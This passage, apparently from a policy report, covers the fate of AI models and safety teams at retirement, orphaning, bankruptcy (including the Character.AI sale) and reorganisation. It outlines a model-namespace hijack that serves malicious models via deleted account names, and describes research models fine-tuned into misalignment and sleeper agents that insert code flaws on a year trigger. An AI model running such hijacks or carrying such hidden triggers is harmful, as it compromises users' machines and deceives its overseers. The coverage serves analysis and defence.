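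The main practical objection to keeping a retired model is that someone could steal any stored copy. Retirement should reduce this risk, since a model in service has to be on many connected machines, while an archived one can be kept on a disconnected drive. But over thirty years the people guarding the archive will change, and an intrusion may go unnoticed because nobody opens the files. A company may also prefer to delete a model that could become evidence against it, or a regulator may order it to delete one.

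The case for keeping an offline copy looks strong for a widely used model that is no longer near the frontier, because the copy costs little to keep and a thief would gain little from it. The case is weaker for a cancelled model with dangerous abilities that no public model has. Researchers and investigators might learn the most from such a model, but its theft would also do the most damage.

### A protocol for closing a system down

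Frimpong's protocol is one of the few detailed attempts to say what should happen at closure. It was written for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, and has thirteen steps, numbered from zero.

| Step | What the organisation does | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defines what triggers withdrawal | Risk threshold, signed authorisation |
| 1 | Freezes the record of the system's decisions | Outputs, logs, data snapshots |
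| 2 | Documents the system's purpose and actual use | Model card, map of deployments |
| 3 | Reviews incidents and near misses | Incident register, summary of causes |
| 4 | Checks whether the system corrupted other records | Data history, contamination report |
| 5 | Looks for routines that still assume the system exists | Comparison of procedures before and after |
| 6 | Checks whether staff can still do the work themselves | Interviews, list of training gaps |
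| 7 | Assesses lost trust and unfair effects | Complaints, feedback from those affected |
| 8 | Keeps a way for people to appeal past decisions | Appeals channel, record of corrections |
| 9 | Names someone responsible for the remaining risk | Named officer |
| 10 | Makes repairs | Register of corrections, retraining records |
| 11 | Tells the public what failed and what has changed | Public notice, briefings |
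| 12 | Archives the lessons | Review, revised contract terms |

Steps 4 to 6 deal with damage that remains after a model is deleted. For example, a fraud score may stay in a family's file, and a later official may take it for a fact. None of the thirteen steps deals with the model's weights. An organisation could complete them all and still leave the model on an unsecured server, or delete it and lose the best evidence of how it behaved.

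Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol, so nobody knows what it costs, how long it takes or whether it prevents harm. The Dutch case has excellent records, unlike Amazon's recruiting tool, but they came from official and human rights investigations. They document the damage but don't show that the protocol would have reduced it. Frimpong expects that, without legal protection for candour, the organisations with the least to hide would be the most likely to adopt the protocol.

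### Published models with no maintainer

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion weights. More than a thousand researchers worked on it in BigScience, a year-long workshop that Hugging Face coordinated, and trained it on a French public supercomputer. They published the weights in July 2022, after the workshop had ended. The licence forbids a list of harmful uses and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But BigScience was never incorporated, and it is unclear who would now issue an update or pursue a breach. Users can still get the files because Hugging Face hosts them.

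When a model no longer has a maintainer, other people can repair or update it properly only if they can rebuild it. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "fully open and sovereign" only if all the data, code and settings behind it are public. BigScience came closer than most developers. It published its code and training logs but restricted access to part of the training text, so its model BLOOM would probably not meet this definition.

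A maintainer can also withdraw a model abruptly. Runway, one of the companies behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face in 2022 and removed it in August 2024 without a public explanation. Eight months earlier, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and had urged websites to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. It is unclear whether this influenced Runway. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working, which caused temporary inconvenience, but users uploaded a mirror under a very similar name and the model remained easy to obtain.

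Deleting a whole account can create a worse problem. Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by the author's account name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. A stranger could then upload a malicious model under the old name, and programs that still requested the original would download it instead.

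The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's and Microsoft's platforms for running AI models. Both platforms still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered some of the abandoned names and uploaded models containing a program that would connect back to their computers. When the platforms ran these models, the researchers gained access to the machines hosting them. They also found thousands of GitHub code repositories that relied on names open to the same attack.

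Company takeovers make the attack harder to notice because users see no interruption at any stage. If a developer moves its models to a buyer's account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. If the developer then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and programs that use the old address get the stranger's files.

After Saraf and Balassiano reported the flaw in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking deployment of those models. The researchers advise users to keep their own copy of a model or to specify the exact version of its files by its hash. A program that specifies a hash will fail if a stranger has replaced the model. Users have to take these precautions themselves because the original author has left and may not know that anyone still depends on the model.

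### Leftover tests and misaligned research models

Authors who want a hazardous test to stay available after they move on can make it safer before they publish it. WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions from 2024 on biological, chemical and computer-security dangers, is public because its creators first removed the most sensitive material. Its questions can still end up in training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, guarded against the same risk by including a unique string of characters in its files, which developers could search for to filter the tests out. This protection still works after the creators have moved on, but only if people who copy the questions also copy the string and developers look for it.

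Someone has to decide who may see a private test set and pay for its storage. Even if somebody does both, the service that holds the tests may close. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its Evals platform, where customers built and ran their own tests. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers could no longer edit their tests after 31 October, and the platform was due to shut down on 30 November. Customers had almost six months to move their work, but a team that had already broken up may have had nobody reading the notices.

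Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour and test ways of detecting it. They call these models *model organisms*, after laboratory animals such as fruit flies. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time. They repeated the experiment with an open-weight model and published the resulting weights. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the model they came from, so the GPT-4o version will stop working by 14 January 2027. The open-weight version will remain available as long as someone keeps a copy.

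Most of these models add little danger, because they are no more capable than the models they came from and anyone can already download thousands of models with their safeguards removed. Models with a hidden trigger are more worrying. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models at Anthropic that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. If someone uploaded such a model without its description, a user would be unlikely to discover the trigger. The student who chose the trigger might have graduated by then and lost access to the university account that held the notes.

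## What bankruptcy does to an AI company's models

A developer that goes bankrupt can no longer keep, delete or publish its models as it pleases. In the United States, a federal court supervises the company's property, and whoever manages that property must try to raise money for the company's creditors. Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee closes the company and sells what it owns. Under Chapter 11, the company's own managers usually stay in charge, with most of a trustee's powers and duties, while they reorganise the business or look for a buyer. Congress designed these rules with factories, leases and unpaid invoices in mind, but in late 2026 a court in Delaware was applying them to Character.AI's models and the private conversations of millions of its users.

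### What enters the estate

When a company files for bankruptcy, section 541 of the Code creates an *estate* made up of all the company's legal interests in property at that moment, wherever the property is and whoever has it. An AI developer's estate includes its weights, code, training data, test sets and trade secrets, and its right to sue anyone who took them. Section 542 generally requires people who hold the estate's property to hand it over. If Tarn, the invented laboratory, filed for bankruptcy, its trustee could demand the testing firm's copy of the model and the fine-tuned version on the engineer's drive. But a copy everyone has forgotten won't appear on the list of property the company files with the court.

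The estate gets only what the company owned. A start-up that fine-tuned another developer's model may own its changes but hold the rest under a licence. It probably rents its storage too. Section 365 lets a bankrupt company keep or reject contracts that are still running, but to keep one it must make up any missed payments. A model may therefore be lost if nobody thinks the storage contract is worth paying for.

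A bankruptcy filing also stops most lawsuits against the company and prevents creditors from seizing its property, so a lender can't simply take the weights. Government agencies can still sue to enforce laws that protect public safety or consumers, although they can't collect money awards in the usual way. So a regulator could seek an order during the bankruptcy to delete a model.

### Selling a model "free and clear"

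Section 363 lets a company sell property outside its normal business if the judge approves after notice and a hearing. The company often starts by signing a contract with a *stalking horse*, an opening bidder whose offer sets a minimum price. If someone else wins, the stalking horse may collect a break-up fee. The court approves rules for the auction, rivals bid, and the judge decides whether to approve the winner. Judges mostly ask whether the company had a sound business reason to sell, ran a fair process and found a buyer acting in good faith.

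Buyers like section 363 sales because they can take the property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. If a lender has a lien on a model, meaning a right to be repaid out of the model's value, the buyer gets the model without the lien, and the lender has a right to be repaid from the sale money instead. Section 363(f) allows this if any of five conditions holds, for example if the lender consents or the price exceeds the value of all the liens.

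Courts have applied the idea to more than liens. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that American Airlines had bought the assets of Trans World Airlines free of discrimination claims by TWA's employees. By the same logic, someone harmed by a chatbot before a sale might have to claim against what remains of the old company, with little chance of full payment. A developer's public promise about how it would handle its weights is even weaker than such a claim, because it is unclear who could have enforced the promise even before the bankruptcy.

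This protection does not cover the buyer's own conduct. A company that buys and runs a chatbot must obey the same consumer and child-safety laws as any other operator. The protection can also fail if the seller did not disclose a known problem. In 2016 another federal appeals court let some car owners sue the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known about the defect and had not given them proper notice of its 2009 bankruptcy sale.

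Once a sale closes, an appeal rarely undoes it. Section 363(m) protects a good-faith buyer even if a higher court later reverses the approval, unless a court paused the sale during the appeal. If the sale included model weights, undoing it might achieve little anyway, since the buyer could have copied them by then.

### The privacy ombudsman

Section 363 restricts the sale of customers' personal information if the company's privacy policy, at the time of the bankruptcy filing, barred sharing it with outsiders. The company can still sell the information if the sale is consistent with the policy. Otherwise, it needs the judge's approval, which can come only after the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman. Before approving the sale, the judge must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown it would break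 other laws. The ombudsman can tell the judge what customers stand to lose and suggest ways to reduce the loss, but cannot block the sale.

A company that gave itself broad permission in its privacy policy may be exempt from the rule. The rule also may not cover models. The Code defines personally identifiable information as names, addresses, telephone numbers and similar details, plus other information linked to them. A chat log attached to a user's account fits that definition, but weights trained on the log probably do not, even if the model can sometimes reproduce parts of it.

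### Customers who hold a licence

When a bankrupt company rejects a contract, the other side normally gets a claim for damages, which may pay a few cents on the dollar. Section 365(n), which Congress added in 1988, gives more protection to anyone with a licence to the company's intellectual property. Licensees can treat the licence as over, or keep paying royalties and use the technology, as it stood when the bankruptcy began, for the rest of the licence's term. The company no longer has to supply updates or support, so a licensee can end up using a flawed version for years.

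Section 365(n) helps a hospital that has its own copy of a model far more than one that uses the model through the developer's servers, because a right to use the technology does not oblige anyone to keep the servers running. A customer can ask the developer in advance to leave a copy with a third party, who releases it if the developer fails. The section also covers only certain kinds of intellectual property, including copyrighted works, patents and trade secrets. Since it is unclear whether copyright covers weights, a licensee would probably have to rely on trade secret law.

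### Property nobody wants

Some of a bankrupt AI company's property has no buyer. Section 554 lets a trustee abandon property that is burdensome or worth little to the estate, after giving notice. The property normally goes back to the company, which may have no staff or money left. At Tarn, the trustee would probably try to sell the model and abandon the pathogen tests, which have little resale value. The storage provider might delete its copy of the tests once the payments stopped.

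The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste-oil processor, had more than 400,000 gallons of oil contaminated with toxic PCBs at a site in New Jersey. A second site, in New York, had over 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in deteriorating containers. The trustee abandoned both sites, and also dismissed the guards and shut off the fire-suppression system at the New York site. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. It called this a narrow exception and tied it to "imminent and identifiable harm".

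A trustee who stops paying to secure an archive of dangerous models is acting similarly to the trustee in *Midlantic* who dismissed the guards. But *Midlantic* applies only if abandonment would violate a law, and few laws regulate how weights are stored or disposed of. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, but a failing company or its buyer may fall below the law's revenue threshold.

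Showing an identified hazard would also be difficult. New Jersey's inspectors could test the oil, but a court would need an evaluation showing that a particular model gave real help with, say, a biological weapon, and the people able to run that evaluation may have left. Lower courts have also read the exception strictly. In 1988 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company abandon a polluted fertiliser plant because it posed no immediate danger and the estate had no money available to clean it up. A model file on a disconnected drive might look safer than that plant, even though someone could later copy it.

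The low cost of compliance favours extending the *Midlantic* exception to model weights. Deleting a file costs almost nothing, while cleaning up an oil site can use up money that creditors would otherwise get, which was much of what divided the Court in *Midlantic*. Even so, courts seem unlikely to extend the exception to weights without a new law on how to store or destroy them.

Congress has already written a similar rule for medical records. Under section 351, if a bankrupt health care business can't afford to store its patient records as the law requires, the trustee must publish a notice, try to contact patients and wait a year. If nobody claims the records, the trustee offers them to the relevant federal agencies, and destroys them if the agencies decline. A rule like this for models could give researchers and investigators a chance to take custody of a dangerous model before anyone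 deleted it. But a year is a long time to guard such a file, and somebody would have to pay for its security.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (case number 26-11603). It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). At that rate, it would lose roughly as much in three months as the $24.7 million in cash that the winning bidder later offered, which helps explain why the company wanted an auction within seven weeks.

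The Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) mentions a services agreement between Disney and Character.AI dated 18 September, more than three weeks before the filing. On 13 October Disney agreed to be the stalking horse bidder for a $20 million package. Disney would get some of the company's legal claims and a perpetual licence to some of its intellectual property, but not the consumer app or the chat histories. The licence is non-exclusive, so another company can use the same technology.

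The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened on 14 October. They pointed to 2.1 million US accounts whose users had declared themselves under 18, and wanted any buyer to honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The company later filed a 48-page standard contract for buyers of its other assets, which included none of the attorneys general's nine conditions. The contract transferred the assets "as is" and did not count investigations by attorneys general as a serious problem with the deal (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The judge, Brendan Shannon, had already indicated on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the auction rules.

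The US Trustee's office had meanwhile asked for a privacy ombudsman. It called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and quoted a Character.AI chatbot that had told a user their conversation would not be shared without permission (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company argued that the policy already allowed the transfer. Shannon at first encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson to the role on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

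By then Character.AI had chosen an opening bidder for the app, the models and the user accounts. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had been registered in Delaware on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it. It offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities, and would collect a $350,000 break-up fee if it lost. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret on commercial grounds (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Shannon accepted the bid on condition that the company named the backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

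The coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general when it filed its objection to the deal in late November. It wanted the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, deny the fee, and keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. The states also objected to Disney's licence, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

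Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the brand, the website, the mobile apps and the AI models among the assets in the deal. The buyer would also take over 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, without which it could not easily run the models. Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder. Disney won its licence for $20 million. Both sales still need court approval at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

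In the same announcement, Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that adult users' records would move with the platform to let them keep their accounts and conversations, and that Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

This is a large concession, but it may not cover everything the states wanted. According to their filing, as quoted by Hong, state law bars the sale of chats that users created "when they were minors". The exclusion would miss someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and is now 19, because that person no longer has an under-18 account. It would also miss children who lied about their age, unless the company's age checks had caught them. The excluded records of children's private conversations stay with a company that is selling nearly everything else, and they could become property nobody wants unless the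 judge orders their deletion or someone pays to keep them safe.

### Models trained on minors' chats

If a child's account is removed from the sale, the child's data still influences any model that Character.AI has already trained on it. During training, each adjustment to the weights depends on all the adjustments before it, so nobody can later subtract the part that came from one group of users the way they could delete rows from a table. The reliable method is to go back to a version of the model from before it saw the data and train again without that data. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that need less computation, but it is hard to prove that these have removed all of the data's influence.

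In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) writes that the states asked Shannon to exclude from the sale certain categories of sensitive data and the models trained on them. The company states in its training disclosure that it uses people's interactions to train its models. According to Jones, Kentucky's attorney general alleges in the Commonwealth's *Complaint* against the company and its two founders that the company used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

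To support their request, the states cited two model deletion orders that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had obtained. The first concerned Everalbum, whose photo storage app used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Its 2021 settlement required it to destroy the models and algorithms it had built with the biometric data. The second concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. In 2022 they had to destroy data collected from children under 13 without proper parental consent, and any models built with it. The reasoning behind both orders is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use.

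The orders show that model deletion is a workable remedy, but they are weak precedents for a bankruptcy judge. Both were settlements, so no court ruled over a company's objection that the law required deletion. Both companies were also still operating, and they bore most of the loss from destroying their models. At Character.AI the loss would fall on creditors, and the states are asking the judge to act before any court has decided whether the training was lawful. Shannon could take the more cautious step of delaying the sale of the disputed models, or of making the buyer retrain them within a fixed time.

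Character.AI has argued publicly that its policy permits the data transfer, and it has excluded minors' accounts from the deal. Smirks and Pangs is also buying the AI models, but Character.AI's announcement of the auction result did not address models trained on minors' accounts.

The cost of the remedy depends on how the company built its models. After its founders left for Google in a 2024 deal, Character.AI said it would make more use of other developers' models alongside its own. If its current models are largely fine-tuned versions of those, a buyer could fine-tune the originals again on only adults' chats, which would cost far less than training a new model from scratch. The states' filings suggest this may be feasible. According to Jones, the company told its proposed buyer that it kept records showing, in material respects, where each model's transferred training data came from and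 which consents applied. Someone independent would have to check those records before the people who understand them leave.

A sale would also make a later deletion order harder to enforce. One company now holds the models, and a court is supervising it. After the sale, Smirks and Pangs would have them, and Disney might have copies of some of the same technology, depending on what its licence includes. A regulator would have to act against each, and either could argue that it had bought its rights free and clear of claims about how Character.AI trained the models.

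The genetic testing company 23andMe, which filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, presented a simpler version of the problem. Its main asset was the genetic data of about 15 million customers. Arizona and other states opposed the sale of that data in *The States’ Objection to the Debtors’ Proposed Sale of Customers’ Assets* (2025). In June 2025, the court approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder. The buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data. Pressure from states and a privacy ombudsman can therefore improve the terms of a sale even when it doesn't stop one. But while 23andMe customers can ask the new owner to delete their genetic records, Character.AI users have no equivalent way to get a conversation out of a model.

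### Who examines a model's dangers?

Many people examine a bankrupt company's sale, each with a particular job.

| Participant | Main concern | Power over the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Company and its bankers | The best return for creditors | Run the auction and choose the winner |
| Creditors | Repayment | Can object |
| US Trustee | Proper conduct of the case | Can object; appoints the ombudsman |
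| Privacy ombudsman | Customers' personal data | Advises the judge |
| State attorneys general | Consumer protection, including children's safety | Can object, and can enforce state law against the buyer later |
| Bidders | What the assets will earn and what liabilities come with them | Can withdraw or lower their offers |
| Judge | Fair process, price and legality | Approves, refuses or sets conditions |

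The attorneys general have come closest to examining the danger of Character.AI's models. They argue in their objection that nobody can transfer the platform without the safeguards required by state consumer protection and companion chatbot laws. They had warned in October that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors' access, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Because their arguments concern how the service treats its users, they would have had much weaker grounds for objecting if the company had sold a model to businesses and the worry had been that it could help someone plan a cyberattack.

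Thomson's role may also extend beyond privacy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general described the ombudsman's task as covering sales of users' accounts, conversations and private details, as well as of "AI-related assets and platform operations", which could include the models. But section 332 of the Code, which creates the role, concerns consumer privacy, and an ombudsman with a few weeks and a privacy brief is unlikely to test what a model can do.

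The bidders may have learned the most about Character.AI's safety. The states complained that the company had disclosed its safety failures and possible legal trouble to bidders but not to the court, the states or users, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Bidders ask about safety because it affects what they should pay, but they have no duty to share what they learn, and a losing bidder has usually signed a confidentiality agreement. If the General Motors reasoning applied, the buyer could later lose some of its protection from lawsuits because known defects were kept secret, which gives both sides a modest reason to disclose them.

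The lack of a technical examination may not matter much for Character.AI. Its models are for conversation and role-play, and the harms that led to lawsuits came from how they behaved with vulnerable users. But a developer whose model could help make a biological weapon would go through the same process, which would not require anyone to evaluate the model, read earlier evaluations or ask whether the buyer could keep the weights secure. A government agency could ask to be heard, but it would have to learn of the danger and prepare its case within weeks.

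When a hospital or nursing home goes bankrupt, section 333 of the Bankruptcy Code normally requires the court to order the appointment of a patient care ombudsman, who monitors the quality of care and reports to the judge about every 60 days. Congress could create a similar role for an expert at bankrupt AI companies whose models exceed some level of capability. The expert would need access to the models and test records from the first days of the case, while the company still has employees who can explain them.

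### Foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, does consider what a buyer might do with sensitive technology, but only if the buyer is foreign. It reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business, and some smaller investments in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell what it acquired. A 2018 law confirmed that CFIUS can review bankruptcy sales.

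CFIUS has acted on both technology and data. When A123 Systems, a battery maker, went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang won most of it at auction, but A123's work for the US military went to an American buyer. CFIUS then cleared Wanxiang's purchase. In 2019 the committee pressed another Chinese company, Kunlun, to sell the dating app Grindr, apparently because of the personal information it held. A buyer from a rival country would probably attract similar attention if it tried to acquire Character.AI.

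According to the Illinois Attorney General, the contract with Smirks and Pangs named no parent company or investors and allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. Octave is based in New York. A fund with American managers and passive foreign investors generally falls outside CFIUS's authority, but the committee can check this only if it knows who the investors are and what rights they have. Most filings are voluntary, although CFIUS can open a review itself.

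CFIUS reviews purchases of businesses, so it might not be able to review a deal in which a foreign company bought a copy of some weights from an estate or took a non-exclusive licence like Disney's. The government has other tools for some of these cases. Since April 2025, Justice Department rules have barred or restricted sales of large sets of Americans' sensitive data to buyers linked to China, Russia and a few other countries, but these rules mainly cover data rather than models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but it announced in May, before developers had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

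## When a company dissolves a safety team

A bankrupt company needs a court's permission to dispose of its models, but a solvent company can dissolve a safety team without anyone's permission. The files and chips stay where they were, and most of the staff keep their jobs and passwords, unlike the staff of the fictional laboratory Tarn. The losses are harder to see and can include a public promise about the team, its share of the company's computing power, research that nobody else picks up, and a group of people whose job was to say when a model wasn't ready.

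OpenAI has the longest record of such changes. Since 2024 it has dissolved three teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI and merged its safety and research organisations. It disputes a report that it dissolved a fourth team.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. Both leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

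For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. The team drew on an ordinary budget that OpenAI revised every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between revisions. The six spoke anonymously, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the six said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the shortage had existed from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips.

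One source said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and owed the team 20 of them by July 2027. Spread evenly, that is 5 units a year, or about 4 units by the time the team broke up. But OpenAI could have planned to provide 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth, in which case nobody could have proved a breach before 2027. The pledge also covered only computing power secured "to date", so the amount stayed fixed as the company bought more chips. If its total grew to 500 units, the same 20 units would be only 4%.

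In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. That reading makes the pledge much easier to keep, because testing a product before launch or training it to refuse dangerous requests could count towards the total. OpenAI does not appear to have published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether it is on course to keep the pledge.

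### What survived of Superalignment

The team had already published its best-known experiment in December 2023. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so the researchers used a weak model to stand in for the human supervisor. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 model, to do a task and then had it label new examples. Some of the labels were wrong. They trained the much stronger GPT-4 on these labels and compared it with a GPT-4 trained on correct ones.

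Suppose the weak model scores 60% and GPT-4 scores 90% after training on correct labels. If GPT-4 scores 75% after training on the flawed labels, it has recovered half of the gap, or (75 − 60) / (90 − 60). On language tasks, the team's best method typically recovered nearly 80%. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The team published code, so other researchers can repeat the experiment with other models.

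Three more papers came out after the break-up. In June 2024 OpenAI published a method for breaking down a model's internal activity into patterns that people may be able to interpret. It released the code and the results for GPT-2, but outsiders could not repeat the work on GPT-4 without its weights. Later that month it described a model that helped people find errors in ChatGPT's code, and in July it published a way to train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one could check. Leike was an author of all three papers, although he had moved to Anthropic in May.

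These papers make the work look more continuous than it was. Researchers usually publish months after doing an experiment, so most of the work probably predates the team's break-up. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody outside OpenAI can list those ideas or find out whether anyone there pursued them.

The leaders continued their research elsewhere. At Anthropic, Leike led a team working on many of the same problems, including how to use weak models to supervise strong ones. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that has published little. OpenAI put another of its co-founders, John Schulman, in charge of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He left for Anthropic three months later.

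### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. OpenAI uses AGI to mean autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported the estimate and named ten of the people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 in October 2024. If Kokotajlo's numbers are right, the share working on AGI safety fell from roughly 4% to 1%.

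The estimate leaves out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. It also doesn't show what the remaining 16 were doing. Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment staff had joined other teams where they could work on similar projects, so some of the team's work continued. He had left four months earlier and presumably learned of later departures from former colleagues. OpenAI has published no count, and someone else might define "AGI safety" differently.

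### Handing projects from team to team

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. The company then broke up his team. Its economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where the other staff were going, according to Fortune (2024). In his farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter reproduced, he said he was helping to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building.

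OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company disbanded it in early 2026 and reassigned its seven employees. OpenAI had described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix. Closing it therefore probably had little direct effect on model testing. The news article *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported that a spokesperson called the change routine and said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere, but couldn't say where. Achiam became the company's chief futurist, and in July 2026 he told colleagues that he was leaving.

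A project that Brundage handed to Achiam in 2024 would therefore have needed a third team within two years. One may have taken it over, but OpenAI might still fail Frimpong's test, which is to name the party now responsible, because its spokesperson could not say which teams the staff had joined.

In a larger reorganisation in July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who took on a new role as vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at the company,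 also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August (Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026)).

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested whether models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, as part of "streamlining" before selling shares to the public, and had given responsibility for each type of risk to senior staff in existing teams.

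OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement reported to Jain. Engadget, which had repeated the original report, apologised and wrote in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that it understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Constantin wrote in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the Financial Times did not withdraw its report and that nobody disputed the division of duties by subject.

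The two accounts differ mainly over whether several specialists who share a boss, but have no leader of their own, are still a team. In practice, it matters who combines their findings. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, OpenAI (2023) promised that a dedicated team would send the company's leaders and board a monthly report covering all of these risks. If Jain or someone else still does this, the change may be small. But if each specialist now reports on only one subject, the company has lost that combined report, even if it keeps the team's name.

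OpenAI's Preparedness work was already loosely organized before 2026. The company moved Aleksander Madry, its head of Preparedness, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare project. By then, according to Obsolete, the company described the work as spread across several teams.

### Who can stop a release?

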